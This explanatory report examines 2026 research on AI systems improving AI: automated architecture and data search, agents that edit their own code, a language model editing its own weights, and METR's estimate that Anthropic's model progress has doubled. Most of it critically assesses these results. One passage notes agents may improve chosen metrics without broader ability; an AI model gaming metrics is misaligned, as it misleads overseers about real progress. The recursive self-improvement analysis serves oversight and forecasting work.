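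To save compute, the search started with small models. The $6ND$ approximation gives the training compute for each stage:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per model | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | $2 \times 10^{18}$ | About 150 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 or 100 billion | $1.2$ or $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 5 |

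In the verification stage, 105 designs beat the baseline. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The two token counts in the last row come from two papers by the same group. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same search with an identical results table but gives 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. Even at 100 billion tokens, the final models used about 13,000 times less compute than a $10^{25}$ FLOP run.

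### The 0.97-point gain

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet on 14 tests. Mamba2, the best human design in the comparison, gained 0.34. The search had used eight of these tests to select designs, and the other six were new:

| Architecture | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
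| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (AI) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet (AI) | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |

FusionGatedFIRNet gained 1.52 points on the eight tests used in the search but only 0.25 on the new ones. The five AI designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the search tests and 0.29 on the new ones. Much of the 0.97-point gain may therefore come from choosing designs that happened to suit the search tests.

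The averages are also noisy, so a half-point difference in this table is a poor guide to which design a developer should use. Gated DeltaNet is a later refinement of DeltaNet, yet it scored 0.58 points lower. That deficit comes from two of the 14 tests, and Gated DeltaNet was ahead on average across the other 12. Alibaba chose Gated DeltaNet for its much larger Qwen3.5 models, which *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) used in the experiment described below.

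The evidence for the AI designs is stronger on perplexity. On Wikipedia text, FusionGatedFIRNet's was 7% lower than DeltaNet's, while Mamba2's was 2% lower. But the comparison matches only model size and training data, not FLOP, and the new designs send information through several parallel paths, which may take more operations per token. The system stopped designs that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, but that still allows differences in compute, so we can't tell how much FusionGatedFIRNet would save. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the designs may run more slowly than the best human ones even after full optimization. The later *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses FLOP-matched training budgets, and warns that agents may improve the chosen metrics without improving broader abilities.

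A third of each design's score during the search came from a language model's ratings of qualities such as elegance and novelty. Xu and colleagues included these ratings to keep benchmark scores from dominating, but a design could therefore advance partly because another AI rated it highly.

They reran the search twice with a newer language model and got similar progress curves. This suggests the search works reliably but does not independently confirm the results at 1.3 billion parameters. The design ideas may be useful elsewhere, since the group reports gains from adding them to Mamba2 and two other architectures.

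The number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues (2025) take as evidence that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries. But each design only had to beat DeltaNet, so the 105 successes are not 105 successive improvements. About 78% of the successful designs from the second half of the search built directly on designs from the first half. Yet the search didn't find successful designs any faster, as it should have if each discovery had made the next one much easier.

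### Extending the loop to data and training

ASI-Evolve applies a similar loop to data and learning algorithms. For data, it wrote cleaning rules for each category of a large collection of academic web text. To avoid training a model for every set of rules, it tried each set on 500 documents and had a language model rate a sample of the results. The final rules reduced the collection from 672 to 504 billion tokens.

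The researchers then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, using about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per model. The model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 for the original text and 42.42 for DCLM, the best of the other human-made datasets. Four multiple-choice tests account for 88% of the 3.96-point gain over the original text. On one of these, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the score rose from 27.5% to 46.1%, where guessing gives 25%. Scores on the other three also started close to guessing. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions at all, which a larger model could probably do without the cleaning.

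For reinforcement learning, ASI-Evolve searched for improvements to GRPO over 300 rounds. It tested candidates on a 4-billion-parameter model and the best ones on a 14-billion-parameter model. The best algorithm raised the score on one olympiad-level maths test from 45.9% to 51.0%, and on a smaller competition test from 67.5% to 80%. Xu and colleagues (2026) report that three algorithms produced significant improvements in every tested domain, including coding and finance.

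One of the new algorithms compares each attempt with every other attempt instead of with the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tanh(r_i - r_j)$$

In the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, the new formula gives each right attempt a weight of +0.61 and each wrong one −0.20. These are GRPO's +1.73 and −0.58 divided by the same number, so the balance within the problem doesn't change. The formula does change the balance between problems. A single right answer out of 16 gets 2.2 times as much weight as each of the four under GRPO, but only 1.25 times as much under the new formula. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this part of the algorithm modestly adjusts how much rare successes count. The algorithm also limits the size of updates differently and randomly ignores some of the most influential tokens.

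People supplied many of the ideas these searches used. A language model traced about half of the ideas in ASI-Arch's 105 successful architectures to the human-written papers and classed only 6.6% as original. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quotes an interview in which Weixian Xu, the lead researcher on ASI-Evolve, said that humans always propose the initial purpose and core ideas. The 0.97 and 0.34 points are test scores, not speeds, although New Atlas describes ASI-Evolve as almost three times faster at improving itself. The search improved small separate models and left the language model that ran it unchanged.

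### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives it tools, instructions and memory. This code is easy to change without training the model. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel Machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests its changes instead. It adds every variant that still runs and can still edit code to an archive, and any of them may become the parent of a new variant.

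Better coding helps such an agent edit itself, so one improvement can make the next easier. But the language model stays fixed, and so does the human-written step that uses past results to select what the agent should improve. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores whole families of related agents to guide its search, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

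Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a project from Meta and several universities, let the agent edit the improvement step as well. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* gives these results from the March version of the work:

| Task | First agent | After self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 |
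| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The coding result was about as good as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. On paper review, an existing human-designed system scored 0.630. If these scores are the share of correct predictions, random guessing would score about 0.5, so the first agent probably failed to give usable answers. Part of the gain would then come from fixing that failure.

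The test most relevant to a self-improvement loop used a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had improved themselves on paper review and robotics and had them produce new agents for grading. After 50 rounds, the new agents had improved by 0.630, while agents made by the original hyperagent had not improved at all. The researchers found that almost all of the benefit came from the edited improvement code, which now included a memory and a record of past performance. This is direct evidence that AI-made changes can make later improvements easier to find.

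It is less clear that the effect builds up over repeated rounds. When the researchers continued the process, the transferred agents had a higher median score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. The process may therefore run out of useful additions, such as a memory, once the code makes good use of the fixed model. These experiments also can't show how much would carry over to a larger model.

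### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that a language model had improved itself by editing its own weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights, a set of graded answers to maths problems, and a Python workspace that blocked gradients and optimizers. In each session, the model could test its edits up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing them.

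One edit by the 27-billion-parameter model shows the method. The model compared its internal numbers on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens, and found a direction $u$ that separated the two groups. It then weakened the output of one layer along that direction:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

If the layer had written 2.0 along $u$, it now wrote 1.9. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

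The best edit, which was even simpler, raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points to 63.8% on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. Most of the gain came from answers that no longer ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered. In another session with a shorter token limit, the original model finished only about a fifth of its practice answers, but 96% of those were correct. So the edit mainly helped the model stop and give an answer, and there is little evidence that it made the model better at mathematics.

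Fan and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a stronger model edited a much smaller one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, reports that those edits stopped one model from repeating itself endlessly but could not improve another that rarely repeated itself. The newsroom also found no independent replication of Fan and colleagues' results ten days after the preprint appeared.

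In a separate test, the 27-billion-parameter model repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged with random noise. The copy's accuracy on maths problems rose from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. The test shows that the model can find a fault in its parameters, but a repair only recovers abilities the model already had.

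The smaller models failed to improve themselves. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, while the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve the problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-improve emerges with scale. But in the one session where the largest model edited itself under the same token limit as the smaller models, it withdrew its edit and gained nothing. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit, which left time for more tests. The largest model clearly chose its edits more carefully, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The study didn't test a larger model, and the 6.6-point gain applies only to maths problems from the same pool as the practice set.

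Fan and colleagues also write that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. The model withdrew its edits in five of them, and the three edits it submitted produced successively higher accuracy. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three unrelated edits would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. The original model also did all the editing, so the experiment did not test whether an improved model would make better edits. To test that, researchers would have to load the edited weights into the model doing the editing and let it continue from there.

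## Anthropic's pace of progress in 2026

In autumn 2026, METR directly measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models. This is hard to infer from individual discoveries because a company makes many changes at once and some overlap. METR concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, so the public can't tell how much of the improvement came from faster computation and how much from better learning.

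### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, hiring and spending on AI agents. They did not get to try the unreleased models.

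METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how the two indexes differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd relays a best guess that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch's more.

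The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and it covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result.

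In the opening of its report, reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explained that a clear acceleration would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find and have depended on growing compute, so progress would probably speed up only if some other input grew remarkably fast.

### How firm is the factor of two?

The estimate has grown as newer models entered the data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes much of the report, cites speedups of 1.5 or more from the system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Models 2,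 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

Public models alone are weaker evidence of a lasting change in pace. They also fit a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Counting the unreleased models makes a lasting change more likely, but outsiders can't test them.

The confidence interval also leaves out some uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other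 companies'.

A slow start would also exaggerate the later speedup. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a speedup of 1.9 times. If the earlier period was unusually poor and the company's normal rate was 12 points a year, the real speedup is only about 1.6 times. METR lists this possibility among its main reasons for caution.

Other evidence suggests the index may miss improvements that matter for research. In Anthropic's August risk report, Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer, so this test doesn't simply track general capability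 either.

Two weeks later, METR published another study, *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It evaluates public models, and its full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

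Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI contributed. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

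Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to the Indian Express, this was double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey. Even accurate answers would not measure the company's rate of progress. If AI speeds up half of a project 12-fold and the other half is waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

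Each Anthropic engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Thomas Kwa of METR tries to estimate from such figures how much more productive the researchers have become. If they once spent half their time coding, and every extra line still required the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The eightfold rise suggests that the other work limits the amount of code less than this assumes. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the extra code may be less useful than the old code.

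Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

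That extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the first quarter. The index also measures who leads the work, not how much it is worth. A company could let Claude lead hundreds of small speedups while people still make the few changes that improve learning the most. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

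### Faster computation or better learning?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This narrows down the possible causes. Take an invented company whose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and whose software becomes three times as efficient, so that its effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Assume also that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by

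$$13.5^{1.9} \approx 140$$

times a year. With training compute still growing 4.5-fold, software would have to improve about 31-fold a year, ten times as much as before. Raising utilization from 40% to 100% would provide a factor of only 2.5, so most of the gain would have to come from better learning, including better data.

The answer could be different with METR's lower figure of 1.3. Software would then have to improve 6.6-fold a year, 2.2 times as much as before. A company could get that extra factor of 2.2 by raising utilization from 40% to 87% in one year. This is unlikely but possible in principle, and a company could do it only once.

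This explanation works only if METR measured training compute by the number of chips and how long they ran. If it counted the operations the chips performed, higher utilization would already show up as faster compute growth, which METR rules out.

Throughput gains could also have helped indirectly by letting Anthropic run more experiments and AI assistants on the same chips. The resulting discoveries would appear in the index as better learning, even if people had made them and AI had contributed only the speedups.

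METR had data that could help separate these effects. Its list, which Thezvi reproduces, includes historical figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning, utilization, inference efficiency and data efficiency. But METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without a way to separate the effects, outsiders can't tell whether AI is finding better ways to learn or mostly helping people get more from existing methods.

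METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against an acceleration that depends mainly on utilization, since METR could see how close utilization was to its limit. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. A year is also too short to show how far improvements in learning could go.

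### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to measure. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

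McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by arguing that the causes of the speedup are commercially valuable and that knowing them could help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it applies most to the information needed to settle the question, because a list of better training methods would help a rival far more than a single figure for the overall speedup.

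Anthropic's public account had also been more cautious than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that it had passed that level, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

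In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In his 5 November post, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety policy.

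### A 52-fold speedup on one task

In one test, Anthropic gives a model some code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. An earlier Claude model achieved a speedup of about 3-fold, and a later one achieved about 52-fold. As in the nanoGPT speedrun, the goal is clear and the model can check its progress with a timer.

A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the original code is very inefficient. If the whole gain came from using the hardware better, the original code used less than 2% of the hardware's capacity. Agents have achieved much smaller speedups on code that experts had already tuned, about 1.5% at best in METR's speedrun test.

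Claude's score on this test shows that it has become much better at optimization, which is useful for new code that nobody has had time to tune. The test doesn't measure whether Claude can find a better way to train models, and a model that scores 17 times as high does not make its developer's models improve 17 times as fast.

Results on well-specified tasks may also fail to carry over to ordinary research. Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's models have made little progress on the company's real research tasks. His argument is compatible with METR's findings, which concern another company and well-specified tasks. But if he is right, scores on such tasks could rise quickly while models get little better at the research required for recursive self-improvement.

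Cunningham and colleagues allow for a milder version of this problem. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Progress could accelerate in the narrow ones alone. If AI gets better only at tasks like the training-code test, even that acceleration could be brief, because these tasks leave little room for improvement.

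### Nine per cent against fifteen

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. They multiplied the three factors in their condition for acceleration, which must together exceed 1. For the returns to research they used a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. For the response of capability to efficiency they used 6.5, the number of points that the Epoch index rises when effective compute grows by a factor of $e$. Progress then accelerates by itself if

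$$1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \varepsilon_{R,C} > 0.15$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to AI capability. Each extra point on the index must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, an extra point of capability eventually adds about another 0.6 of a point through better research, which is too little to sustain an acceleration.

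A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. If one point leads to another 0.6, which leads to about 0.34, and so on, the total is about 2.4 points. In the model, progress would eventually be 2.4 times as fast as without the feedback, but would then stay at that rate as long as outside inputs kept growing steadily.

METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop that remains below the threshold. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace had settled, each point of progress would lead to only about 0.4 of another point. But the pace may not have settled, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubling makes that more plausible, but it does not show that progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips.

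The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms improve. If research inputs triple each year and the value of 6.5 is right, other estimates give very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
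| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's newsletter) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, 9% would already be enough, but under the first, which may be more relevant to a loop on fixed hardware, AI would have to help research far more than it does now. So neither the 9% estimate nor METR's factor of two can settle the question.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the productivity gain from a company's spending. Existing data imply that one point of capability is worth about 15–30% more AI researchers. The effect of that point on all research is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For the effect to reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. They think the share is probably still small, though it may be rising fast. They quote OpenAI's statement in July that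 the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

That growth makes the acceleration at AI companies harder to interpret. A company can speed up progress for a while by moving more of its chips to running AI researchers, just as it could by hiring, even if the feedback loop isn't getting stronger. To distinguish added resources from a stronger loop, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending, how fast their algorithms improve and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Anthropic could include these figures in its promised report without describing the methods behind them. It would also have to separate utilization from learning efficiency to show which kind of gain AI is producing.
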